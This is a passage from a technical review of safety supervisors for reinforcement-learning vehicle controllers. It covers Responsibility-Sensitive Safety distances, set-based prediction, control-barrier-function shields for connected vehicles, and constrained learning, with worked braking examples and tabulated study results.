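safe distance = v_rear ρ + ½aρ² + (v_rear + aρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_front² / (2 b_front)

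If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s and the rear car accelerates at no more than 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the rear car travels 12.9 m before it brakes and 58.5 m while braking. The front car stops after 39.1 m, so the safe distance is 32.3 m. Other limits give very different results for the same two cars:

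| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance | A gap of 12.5 m is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32.3 m | Unsafe |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 17.7 m | Unsafe |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16.8 m | Unsafe |
| 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 3.5 m | Safe |

The last row might suit a CAV that learns of its leader's braking by radio. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a more cautious example, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At 25 m/s, these values require a gap of 50.4 m, or a time headway of two seconds. The gap is this long because the rear car's 4 m/s² is meant to be comfortable braking.

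RSS defines any shorter distance as dangerous, which is a more cautious label than "inevitable collision state" because a collision may still be avoidable. At 32 m in the first example, the rear car can drop back if the front car isn't braking.

The formula can fail if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose a car at 25 m/s follows a lorry at 20 m/s and reacts instantly when the lorry brakes. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car stops after 39 m and the lorry after 50 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car gains 3.1 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so if the gap is only 2 m, the car hits the lorry while both are still moving.

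### The proper response

When the distance becomes dangerous, RSS prescribes a proper response for each driver. The rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at b_rear or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than b_front.

This rule keeps the cars apart indefinitely. When the distance first becomes dangerous, the rear car has just enough room to carry out its response. It either regains a safe distance or stops behind the front car, and the same argument then applies again. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that two cars in one lane never collide under these rules if they start at a safe distance and respect the limits.

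When the ego vehicle has several neighbours, the program calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. In the earlier example with a stationary car ahead and another alongside, checking pairs separately missed a collision because the two escape manoeuvres conflicted. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid such conflicts by restricting the responses a car can be required to make. For example, a car never has to speed up for a vehicle behind it, because it might have to brake for one ahead at the same moment.

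For lane changes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, which must leave room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting. If two cars are driving straight ahead, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², each may drift 0.25 m, so they need 0.5 m between them plus a small margin. A situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. The response depends on which distance became too short last.

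In the lane-changing scene from the first section, the new follower is 25 m behind the ego vehicle, measured bumper to bumper, and both travel at 25 m/s. With the limits in the first row of the table, the lengthwise distance is already too short. When the ego vehicle moves left, the sideways distance becomes too short too, so it has to stop moving sideways. With a 35 m gap, it could complete the lane change, and the follower would have to brake if the gap later shrank. A follower who takes one second to react would need a gap of 52.8 m.

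RSS permits some lane changes that force the driver behind to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which all other drivers must be able to continue undisturbed, but rejected it because a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

The word "responsibility" in the name refers to the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. If two cars collide, RSS holds responsible whoever failed to carry out the proper response. Hasuo compares the rules to a contract in which each driver keeps to the limits and may plan on the assumption that the others do too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone complies, no collisions happen. They also require the ego vehicle to evade a car that does not respond properly, provided that it can do so without endangering anyone else. To plan the evasion, the ego vehicle assumes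 that the other car will keep its present acceleration, which is not guaranteed.

### Every position a driver could reach

Set-based prediction applies the same kind of limits to a whole scene. It computes every position that another vehicle could occupy at each moment in the near future. A car at 25 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² will travel between 21 and 29 m in one second, and between 34 and 66 m in two. A plan is safe if, at each moment, it keeps the ego vehicle out of every position that another vehicle could occupy at that moment.

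The regions soon grow too large to avoid, so the program looks only a few seconds ahead. To keep the vehicle safe after that, the plan must end in a state from which a fail-safe controller can take over. This is a simple controller that the designers have already proved safe, such as one that follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance.

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) built such a system for lane changing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. The agent chooses whether to change to the left lane, change to the right lane or continue. A safety layer checks these actions before the agent can choose:

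1. A tool named SPOT predicts the regions that other vehicles could occupy, given physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on driving backwards.
2. A planner converts each action into possible trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds.
3. The program adds full braking to the end of each trajectory. This tests whether the ego vehicle would end in an invariably safe state, from which it can remain safe indefinitely if the others keep to their limits.
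4. A mask removes every action without a safe trajectory, and the agent chooses among the rest.
5. If no action is left, a verified cruise controller takes over.

The mask works like the one Chen and colleagues used to block actions such as leaving the road, but at each decision the program recalculates which actions it must block.

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested the agent on 5.1 hours of German motorway traffic that a drone had filmed. In each scenario of about 12 seconds, they removed one recorded car. The agent started in that car's place and had to reach the point where the car had ended up. They tried two neural networks, one of which had a memory of earlier observations:

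| Network | Safety layer | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | No | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With memory | Yes | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory | No | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Without memory | Yes | 0% | 75.4% |

The agents with the safety layer also caused no collisions during training. They needed a third as many training steps, but each step took about 49 times as long, so training took about 16 times as long.

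Most of this evidence is about following other cars. The trained agents changed lanes about once in five scenarios, and the recorded drivers about once in ten, because the traffic was light and most goals did not require a lane change.

Agents trained with the safety layer did not learn to drive safely without it. When Krasowski and colleagues removed the layer after training, the agents collided in 23% and 27% of the tests, compared with about 1% for agents that had trained without it. The agents trained with the layer had never experienced the dangerous situations or the resulting penalties. Agents that trained without the layer and received it only for the test caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, so a designer who trains in simulation can add the layer after training.

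The system meets several of Lenka and Bouroche's requirements for a supervisor. It works with discrete actions, allows for drivers outside its control and needs no list of unsafe states. But it needs a fail-safe controller, which is a kind of recovery policy, and only one vehicle was learning.

### The price of caution

A supervisor that allows for the worst case may leave the car little room to drive. Suppose two cars in the target lane travel at 25 m/s with a 70 m gap between them. If the rear car might accelerate at 8 m/s² and the front car might brake at 8 m/s², only 12 m of that gap is certain to be free after 2.7 seconds. Human drivers would readily change lanes here because they expect the driver behind to make room. Krasowski and colleagues found that their agent drove more cautiously than people in dense traffic, though its average speed over all scenarios was almost the same as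 that of human drivers.

The loss was much greater in urban traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used a simpler check that takes less time to compute. An invariably safe braking set contains the positions and speeds in a lane from which the ego vehicle can still stop behind every vehicle ahead. For a lane change, the planned trajectory must stay within the safe sets of both the current lane and the target lane. At junctions, a second check keeps the ego vehicle out of any area that another vehicle could reach at the same time. The program tests two fail-safe manoeuvres, braking to a stop and accelerating out of the junction before braking. It assumes that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s².

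They trained agents on recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen, with both checks, one or neither. The ranges cover the three junctions:

| Safety checks | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–75% | 1.4–7.2% |
| Lanes only | 55–76% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Junctions only | 30–52% | 2.4–4.9% |
| Both | 25–30% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from the junction check. The program ignored traffic lights and signs, so it had to allow for cars that would have waited. Krasowski and colleagues left out a fourth junction because the supervised agent mostly stopped there. They attribute this to the cautious choice of limits and expect more traffic rules to help, since each rule reduces the movements the program has to allow for.

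The lane check took much less computation. At two of the three junctions, agents with only this check reached the goal more often and collided less often than unsupervised agents. At the third, they did slightly worse on both measures. Removing bad actions can make a task easier to learn because the agent has fewer options to explore.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, found a similar benefit on motorways. Wang turned the safe distances to the vehicles ahead and behind into CBFs, so the supervisor could make slight corrections to steering and acceleration instead of blocking a whole manoeuvre. On recorded German traffic, the supervised agent reached the goal in 93% of tests and never collided, while the unsupervised agent reached it in 83% and collided in 3%. The agent from the 2020 lane-changing study reached the goal in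 86% of the same tests.

In a traffic simulator where the other cars reacted to the ego vehicle, supervision did reduce how often the agent reached the goal, from 88% of scenarios to 69%. When Wang penalized the agent during training for every correction by the supervisor, the figure rose to 82%, still with no collisions. This agent also relied less on the supervisor. Without it, the agent collided in 4% of tests on the recorded traffic, compared with 29% for the agent trained without the penalty.

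Wang's limits are much less cautious than those in the first RSS example. For simplicity, Wang sets the reaction time to zero and lets all cars brake equally hard, so the required distance between two cars at the same speed is zero. These assumptions may explain part of the good performance, and they would not be safe with human drivers behind.

### Drivers who break the rules

All these guarantees depend on other drivers keeping to the assumed limits. Suppose the ego vehicle follows its leader at a safe distance, both at 25 m/s, when a third car cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle can't stop in time to avoid a crash, even though the other driver is to blame under RSS.

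The studies of learning agents count collisions in a similar way. Krasowski and colleagues excluded collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as being hit from behind, from both the motorway and the urban results. This was reasonable because recorded cars cannot react to the ego vehicle, whereas a real driver might have braked. But the 0% rate means only that the agent caused no collisions, and other cars may still have hit it.

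A crash can also happen without anyone involved being responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that follows another at a safe distance. The leader swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car, and the follower may be unable to stop or swerve in time. The leader broke the rules, but it is not part of the collision. The follower did nothing wrong, because RSS allows it to assume that its leader also keeps a safe distance. Without this assumption, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² would have to stay at least 45 m behind every vehicle that might hide an obstacle, much further than people keep on motorways.

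*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises a different problem with blame. Judged by the rules alone, a vehicle that departs from its proper response behaves wrongly, even if it helps other road users by doing so, for instance by accelerating out of the way of a car that cannot stop.

Supporters of RSS reply that nobody can guarantee more, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if they all close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect a world without accidents but values clear rules on liability, because without them manufacturers face risks they cannot estimate.

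A supervisor can still be useful after another driver has broken the rules. If an illegal cut-in makes it impossible to satisfy all the constraints, Wang's system first relaxes the required distance to the car behind, so the ego vehicle may come closer to that car but must not hit it. The system then allows the ego vehicle more than one time step to return to the safe set. Wang admits that the worst case assumed for a car cutting in is not formally correct, but argues that the system still guarantees "legal safety" because this case arises only when another driver has broken the law.

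Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, measured what happens when drivers force their way in. Their supervisor checks whether the ego vehicle is a safe distance from each of four neighbours, then uses a table to determine whether it may speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. Up to eleven neural networks, trained on different subsets of these actions, then propose moves until the table allows one. If all four distances are too short, the table allows the vehicle only to keep its speed, though no calculation shows that this is safe. The system has no verified fail-safe controller for such cases.

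In ordinary three-lane traffic, the ego vehicle had no collisions. In an adversarial version, cars in the next lane could suddenly move over when the ego vehicle was close, with probability 1/9 for aggressive drivers and 1/27 for cautious ones. The ego vehicle then collided in 13.4% of episodes. On a two-lane road with adversarial traffic, it collided in about 7%, compared with 95% for an agent without any safety method. The supervisor prevented most collisions even though the other drivers broke the rules, but the paper's conclusion that the vehicle drives without collisions after training holds only for ordinary traffic.

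The tests were also easier than motorway driving. The simulator gave the supervisor the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and the assumed reaction time was one simulation step of 0.125 seconds. The ego vehicle drove at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h). At the assumed maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², it could stop from that speed in about 8 m, compared with 52 m from 25 m/s.

### Where the limits come from

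In highway-env, the designer knows that no human-driven vehicle brakes harder than 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle also brakes at 6 m/s², chooses an action five times per second and accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², it can safely follow at 25 m/s with a gap of 7.6 m. On a real road, a driver could brake at 9 m/s², and the same gap would be too short.

If the designer assumes a very high maximum braking rate for the front car, hardly any driver will exceed it, but the ego vehicle will fall far behind. In the extreme case, where RSS assumes every car ahead can stop instantly, the safe distance in the first example grows from 32.3 to 71.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, since they determine what drivers may expect of each other. The values could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry and icy roads.

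Assuming a higher braking limit can be less cautious than assuming a lower one. In their lane-changing study, Krasowski and colleagues penalised the agent for following too closely, using a formula that assumed a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and a maximum braking of 11.5 m/s² for all vehicles. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, this gives a safe distance of 31 m. If both cars could brake at only 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 41 m. The formula would then overstate how hard both cars can brake, which matters more for the faster car because it needs more room to slow down.

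The safe distance depends just as much on the response time. In the first example, each additional tenth of a second adds about 4 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where a slow connection could delay the response.

Researchers have also begun to estimate the limits from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting the movements of other road users, uses their past trajectories to estimate how hard they can accelerate, brake and swerve. This is meant to avoid the excessive caution of fixed limits, since these abilities vary with the road surface, weather, vehicle and driver. But drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so in an emergency they may exceed limits estimated from ordinary driving.

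Suppose a program infers that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s². The safe distance in the first example then shrinks from 32.3 to 19.3 m. If that car instead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle may hit it at a relative speed of about 10 m/s.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing whether the assumed limits cover all the behaviour in a set of recordings, but this test can't account for behaviour that no one has recorded. Strauss and Mitsch use their proof to derive monitors, which check on the road whether the cars still move as the proof assumes. But a monitor can detect that the driver ahead is braking harder than assumed only after the braking has begun, and by then the gap may already be too short.

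## Safety shields for connected vehicles and their results

A CAV can announce by radio that it is about to brake, so the cars behind it can react before the gap shrinks. Two research groups have built safety supervisors, which they call shields, for vehicles that share such information. Han and Miao at the University of Connecticut began in 2020, and Hegde and Bouroche at Trinity College Dublin published three designs between 2024 and 2026. Both groups apply CBFs, which need continuous inputs, to learners that choose discrete actions. Lenka had tried to remove this mismatch by having the learner choose continuous actions, but training then failed.

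### Testing a decision before carrying it out

In the system of Han and Miao (2020), in *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a learning vehicle decides twice per second whether to keep its lane, change left or change right. A controller that runs 100 times per second handles steering and acceleration. A program tests each decision first:

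1. It calculates the steering and acceleration that the chosen action requires.
2. It looks for the closest inputs that satisfy the CBF condition.
3. If such inputs exist, the vehicle carries out the action.
4. If not, the program tests the other actions, starting with the one that the learner rates highest.
5. If no action passes, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

The CBF therefore never has to handle the action "left", only the steering and acceleration that "left" requires.

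Han and Miao tested a safety check based on a control barrier function (CBF) with 100 to 900 vehicles on a looped three-lane road. Without the check, episodes soon ended in a collision. Even after 2,000 training episodes in the lightest traffic, an unusually long episode lasted only 18 decisions. With the check, episodes ran their full 2,000 decisions. The program replaced 4,416 actions per episode in the lightest traffic and 242,976 in the densest. Han and Miao count each replacement as an avoided collision, but this overstates the number, because a CBF also rejects actions that would only have reduced the safety margin too quickly.

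Their safety proof assumes that the optimisation has a solution in every safe state, so it does not cover the emergency stop that the vehicle needs when there is none. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out the same gap in a later version of this shield.

### A filter below the decision layer

In their survey, Hegde and Bouroche called for lane-changing learners with continuous control. Their own first design, CBF-CAV, kept the discrete learner and put the continuous part below it. *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions* (2024) describes this design but does not test it. The learner picks one of the usual five actions, a simple feedback controller converts it into acceleration and steering, and a CBF filter corrects the result. The filter changes how the car carries out the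 action, so "faster" can turn into gentle braking, whereas Han and Miao's program picks a different action.

This removes the discrete-action problem that led Lenka to change the learner. Lower-level controllers in highway-env already turned "left" into a steering angle, so a filter could have corrected their output.

The safety condition for two vehicles contains the inputs of both. A follower can solve this condition once its leader has shared its input, so the CAVs choose their inputs one after another, from the front of the group to the back.

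For a lane change, CBF-CAV combines the two distances to the new leader in one function:

h = lengthwise distance / safe lengthwise distance + sideways distance / safe sideways distance − 1

With lanes 4 m wide and cars 2 m wide, the safe sideways distance is 2 m. When the ego vehicle has moved over enough to leave only 1 m, half the safe lengthwise distance is enough. The function that sets this distance changes smoothly as the car crosses the line, which avoids the jump when a supervisor switches from one leader to another. The design has no such function for the new follower, and it works only on two-lane roads.

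### The Hybrid Safety Shield

Hegde and Bouroche (2025), in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, built and tested a successor, the Hybrid Safety Shield (HSS). The learner decides five times per second, and the layers below it run 15 times per second, so the shield checks each decision three times while the car carries it out:

1. The policy picks an action, for example "faster".
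2. The feedback controller converts it into an acceleration and a steering angle.
3. The program calculates the ego vehicle's speed one step later. It also calculates the leader's speed at that time if the leader does the worst it can, which is to brake as hard as possible.
4. An optimisation finds the smallest change to the ego vehicle's speed that satisfies the safety condition and that the car can physically achieve.
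5. The program converts the corrected speed back into an acceleration.

The safety function requires a time headway of half a second:

h = gap − 0.5 × ego speed − buffer

For a car that accelerates at up to 3 m/s², the buffer is about 10 cm. It allows for the longer distance the car will need if it speeds up during the step. The condition limits how much of h the car may use up in one step:

h after the step ≥ (1 − η) × h now

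Hegde and Bouroche set η to 0.0325. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches at 25 m/s, its leader drives at 20 m/s, and the worst-case braking is 6 m/s². The shield then does not change the speed until the gap shrinks to about 24 m, when it starts braking gently at about 2 m/s².

The shield is called hybrid because steering follows a rule instead of an optimisation. The car may change lanes only while the gaps to the new leader and the new follower both satisfy the condition. If either gap stops satisfying it during the lane change, the car steers back into its old lane. The headway required for the new follower depends on the follower's speed.

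In the lane-changing scene from the first section, the new follower is 25 m behind at 25 m/s. HSS requires only 12.6 m and allows the move, whereas RSS with the limits used earlier would require 32.3 m. HSS does stop the ego vehicle from pulling out 25 m in front of a car approaching at 40 m/s, because the gap would shrink by about 1 m per step and the condition allows only 0.16 m.

Hegde and Bouroche tested HSS on a motorway with a 100 m merging section, in light traffic (two to six CAVs) and moderate traffic (four to eight). They compared it with the merging controller of Chen and colleagues without a supervisor. The figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds:

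| Traffic | Controller | Crashes in 100 test episodes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | With HSS | 0 | 28.4 m/s |
| Light | Without a shield | 6.3 | 27.7 m/s |
| Moderate | With HSS | 0 | 26.5 m/s |
| Moderate | Without a shield | 5 | 27.3 m/s |

The shield prevented all the crashes with almost no loss of speed, although 100 episodes are too few to detect rare failures. In the test episodes run during training in moderate traffic, the headway never fell below 0.5 seconds. Hegde and Bouroche left out denser traffic because it might offer too few chances for a safe lane change.

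### What the designers supplied by hand

HSS needs no list of unsafe states, but its designers gave it a lot of other information:

| Input | In HSS | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe headway | 0.5 s | The car ahead brakes harder than the ego vehicle can |
| Vehicle model | Known equations and acceleration limits | The road is wet or the brakes are worn |
| Starting positions | CAVs 50 m apart | A car joins the road too close to another |
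| Communication | No delays or lost messages | The radio link is poor |
| Other vehicles | Only CAVs | A human driver is nearby |
| Coefficient η | 0.0325 | Speeds or brakes differ from those in the simulation |

The starting positions matter because a CBF can only keep a vehicle in the safe set if it starts there.

Hegde and Bouroche used binary search to find a coefficient, η, that kept the cars within the headway limit and made the corrections smooth. The value they found probably reflects the cars' stopping distances. When a stationary car is ahead, the shield forces the ego vehicle to brake once the gap falls to about 2.55 seconds of driving. At 30 m/s, the highest speed that the reward encourages, this is 77 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop, so it just avoids a crash. At 36 m/s (130 km/h), the shield would force braking at 92 m, but the car would need 108 m to stop.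 If η were 0.1, the shield would not force braking at 30 m/s until the gap was 35 m. A coefficient that works in the simulator could therefore be wrong for a faster road or a heavily loaded van.

HSS meets only some of Lenka and Bouroche's requirements. It handles several learners with discrete actions and has no recovery policy, but it does not handle uncontrolled vehicles. It uses a headway formula instead of a list of unsafe states, but the formula is also prior information.

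### Two cars 12.5 metres apart

At 25 m/s, a headway of half a second is 12.5 m. Suppose two CAVs drive this far apart and the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle behind it brakes equally hard at the same moment, both need 39.1 m to stop and the gap stays at 12.5 m. If the ego vehicle brakes just as hard but half a second late, it uses up the whole gap.

If the ego vehicle reacts at once but can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 52.1 m to stop, and the gap would have to shrink by 13.0 m. The gap is shorter than that, so the ego vehicle hits the stationary leader at about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), although it kept the required headway until the leader braked. The 10 cm buffer is too small to prevent the collision.

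The problem gets worse at higher speeds. With these brakes, the two stopping distances differ by

v²/12 − v²/16 = v²/48

while the rule requires a gap of v/2. The rule is sufficient up to 24 m/s. At 30 m/s, it requires 15 m, the cars need 18.8 m, and the impact speed rises to 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

HSS keeps a following car about 1 m further back than the rule requires, because it assumes the leader will brake hard in the next step. The extra metre would barely prevent the collision at 25 m/s and would not prevent the one at 30 m/s. The problem cannot appear in the merging experiment if all the cars have the same brakes, and Hegde and Bouroche mention only one acceleration range for all of them.

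An earlier shield from Miao's group includes the missing term. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the safe distance as

c₁ × ego speed + c₂ × (ego stopping distance − leader's stopping distance) + D

The first term allows for a delayed reaction, the second allows for differences in speed and braking, and D is a fixed margin. In the example, the difference in brackets is the 13.0 m that the headway rule leaves out. The formula resembles the safe distance in RSS, and it also requires the designer to know how hard each car can brake.

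### Looking ahead until every car has stopped

HSS assumes the worst about the leader for only one step, a fifteenth of a second. Xu and colleagues explain why such one-step conditions can fail. The condition lets the car keep its speed while the gap is large, and may not require braking until the car can no longer stop in time. No available input then satisfies it. For such cases, HSS has a slack variable that lets the optimisation violate the condition for a large penalty, so the program always returns a command, but the guarantee is lost.

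Xu and colleagues extended the look-ahead. For each possible command, their filter simulates the car carrying it out for one step, then every vehicle braking as hard as possible along its route until it stops. It records the smallest distance between vehicles, or to the edge of the lane, and applies the CBF condition to that distance instead of the present one. If full braking is safe now, it will still be safe after the next step, so the filter always has a solution. With the correct brake limits, the simulation would show the missing half metre in the example, and the filter would reject the 12.5 m gap.

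Xu and colleagues tested filters on learned policies that collided often, at a simulated roundabout and intersection with 12 to 16 CAVs. Without a filter, the cars had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. A one-step version of the new filter, which modelled vehicle shapes exactly, as the full version does, reduced this to 0.61. The full version had no collisions in 60 one-minute runs. They did not test HSS, but in all the one-step filters they tried, every collision followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution.

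Predictive shielding, the approach behind MAMPS, also prevented all collisions in these tests. It switched cars to full braking 66 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps, compared with 3 for the new filter, which can correct a command slightly instead of replacing it.

The filter looks further ahead by using a recovery policy (full braking), one of the things Lenka and Bouroche had hoped to do without. The guarantee also requires every vehicle on the road to run the filter and broadcast its state and route without delay.

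### Commands instead of worst cases

HSS struggles in dense traffic because a car that assumes worst-case behaviour from its neighbours finds few gaps. Hegde and Bouroche (2026), in *A Collaborative Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changes*, replaced part of this assumption with information from the neighbours. In their Multi-Agent Safety Shield (MASS), each CAV broadcasts its state and its speed command after its shield has corrected it. The cars that depend on that CAV use this command in their calculations instead of assuming the hardest possible braking.

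A program works out which commands each car needs. A car that stays in its lane needs its leader's command. If a car from the next lane has started to move in ahead of it, that car counts as the leader. A car that is changing lanes needs the commands of the leaders in both lanes. It does not wait for the new follower's command, because the new follower may be waiting for the lane-changing car's command, and then neither could decide. MASS still assumes the worst case for the new follower.

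A radio message can supply safety information that no sensor can measure. Radar shows how fast the leader is driving now, while the message contains its speed in the next step. This information is valid only for that step, and only if the leader does what it has announced. Waiting for messages also takes time. If 11 CAVs in a row must decide one after another within a fifteenth of a second, each has about 6 milliseconds to receive a message, calculate and reply. The filter of Xu and colleagues avoids this wait. It gives each of two neighbouring cars a share of the permitted loss of distance in advance, usually a larger one for the car behind, so each can decide without the other's command.

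Hegde and Bouroche also changed the reward. They removed the collision penalty, since the shield was there to prevent collisions, and rewarded cars for driving close together. They tested all combinations with 7 to 11 CAVs, five random seeds and 100 episodes per policy:

| Shield | Reward | Cars that merged | Average speed | Minimum headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS | New | 83.4% | 24.7 m/s | 0.59 s |
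| MASS | Original | 69.3% | 23.2 m/s | 0.59 s |
| HSS | New | 70.0% | 23.9 m/s | 0.64 s |
| HSS | Original | 52.8% | 22.0 m/s | 0.72 s |
| Supervisor of Chen and colleagues | Original | 89.1% | 25.8 m/s | 0 s |
| None | Original | 76.9% | 26.3 m/s | 0 s |

Communication explains only part of the rise from 52.8% to 83.4%. The new reward and the new shield contributed roughly equally, since either alone raised the figure to about 70%. Within the shield, the shared commands probably mattered less than the priority for merging cars. Knowing the leader's command saves a following car only the extra metre or so that HSS adds. With the priority, a car treats a merging vehicle as its leader and drops back to make room.

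With MASS, one car in six did not merge. The supervisor of Chen and colleagues let more cars merge, but the minimum headway was zero, which means that some of them collided. Hegde and Bouroche do not report how many collided, so we can't tell how much the additional merges reduced safety.

The new reward makes the policy dependent on the shield. At 25 m/s, the headway term is −0.69 at a gap of 25 m, zero at 12.5 m and +0.69 at 6.25 m. If the shield failed, a car would get a higher reward for driving dangerously close and no separate penalty for crashing. Xu and colleagues instead penalised the policy whenever their filter had to correct it. After this training, their policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre with the filter switched off, down from 0.89 before.

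### Human drivers among the connected cars

HSS, MASS and the filter of Xu and colleagues all assume that every vehicle is a CAV, and all three papers leave mixed traffic to future work. The assumption matters most for the car behind, because after a lane change HSS relies on the new follower's own shield to keep the gap safe, and a human driver has no shield. At 25 m/s, a driver who brakes as hard as the ego vehicle but takes one second to react needs a gap of 25 m, twice what HSS requires. For CBF-CAV, Hegde and Bouroche suggested keeping larger distances from human drivers and assuming worst-case behavior from them.

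Xu and colleagues compared their cars with human drivers using recordings of 1,264 vehicles at a German roundabout, replacing every driver with a filtered policy. The median journey time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions. Most of the time saved came from entering the roundabout sooner. The policies were equally likely to enter or wait when the next car was 1.4 seconds away, compared with 3.9 seconds for people. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it permits an entry that forces a circulating car to brake. In one case, the circulating car slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. A human driver in that car would not have received the message and might not have braked in time.

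Miao's group has tested shields in mixed traffic. *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) that share their actions and what their cameras and lidar detect. A car can then receive data about an obstacle around a corner before its own sensors detect it. With 30 vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA, the average speed rose from 60 mph when all were human-driven to 66 mph when all were CAVs.

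The study reports no unsafe actions at any traffic density. It counts an action as safe if it keeps the CAV more than 18.5 m from the vehicles ahead, and the shield blocks all other actions. The result therefore shows that the shield enforced its own rule. The rule does not cover vehicles behind the CAV, so it would allow the CAV to cut in just ahead of a human driver.

The comparison in that study is also doubtful. Han and colleagues list how many unsafe actions a learner without a shield took at nine traffic densities. All nine numbers are identical to those Han and Miao published in 2020 for the actions their own program replaced, so the later numbers cannot count as new evidence.

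The hazard tests by Zhang and colleagues are more informative because they include drivers who behave badly. In these CARLA simulations, a vehicle without a radio runs a red light or suddenly brakes hard in front of the CAVs. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision:

| Scenario | No shield | Shield | Shield, no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, red light ignored | 20% | 94% | 44% |
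| Highway, sudden braking | 2% | 90% | Not reported |
| Highway with ten vehicles, sudden braking | 0% | 78% | 48% |

The shielded CAVs had no collisions without a hazard vehicle, but with one they crashed in up to 22% of runs, even though the safe distance allowed for reaction time and braking. One possible reason is that the CAVs' braking action used at most half of the brake's range, while the hazard vehicle used at least 90%. If the emergency stop did not brake harder, this is the same problem as the 12.5 m one.

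Communication made a large difference even though the hazard vehicle sent no messages. At the intersection, other CAVs or roadside sensors could report it before the ego vehicle saw it. On the highway, each CAV knew when another was about to change lanes. However, the CAVs had trained with this information, and they would probably have done better in the tests without it if they had also trained without it.

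## Learning which states are unsafe from data

The shields for connected vehicles rely on hand-written formulas, such as a minimum headway. A designer without such a formula can try to learn the unsafe states from driving data. How much the designer must still specify depends on whether the data contain collisions and how the program uses the data.

### Collisions as a cost

Constrained reinforcement learning takes collisions out of the reward and counts them separately, as a cost. The designer sets a limit d, and training looks for the policy with the

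highest expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected total cost is the share of episodes that end in a collision. The method needs only a signal that a collision has happened, which every traffic simulator provides, and does not need a safe set.

Most programs enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that changes during training:

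maximise: return − λ × (cost − d)

after each update: λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

Chen and colleagues set their collision penalty to 200 by hand, whereas here the program finds the penalty weight, λ. Suppose the crash-rate limit d is 0.01 and the cars crash in 5% of episodes. Then λ rises until the crash rate has fallen to 1%. If the rate drops to 0.5%, λ falls again and the agent can take more risks. Wherever speed and safety conflict, the best policy under this rule therefore crashes in 1% of episodes, the most the limit allows.

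The limit also applies only to the average over all episodes. If a tenth of all episodes take place in dense traffic, a policy can crash in 10% of those and still meet the 1% limit, as long as it crashes in no others. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a stricter variant in which the multiplier λ(s) depends on the state, so that the limit applies to the expected cost from each state. No policy can meet the limit from an inevitable collision state, so λ(s) would keep growing there.

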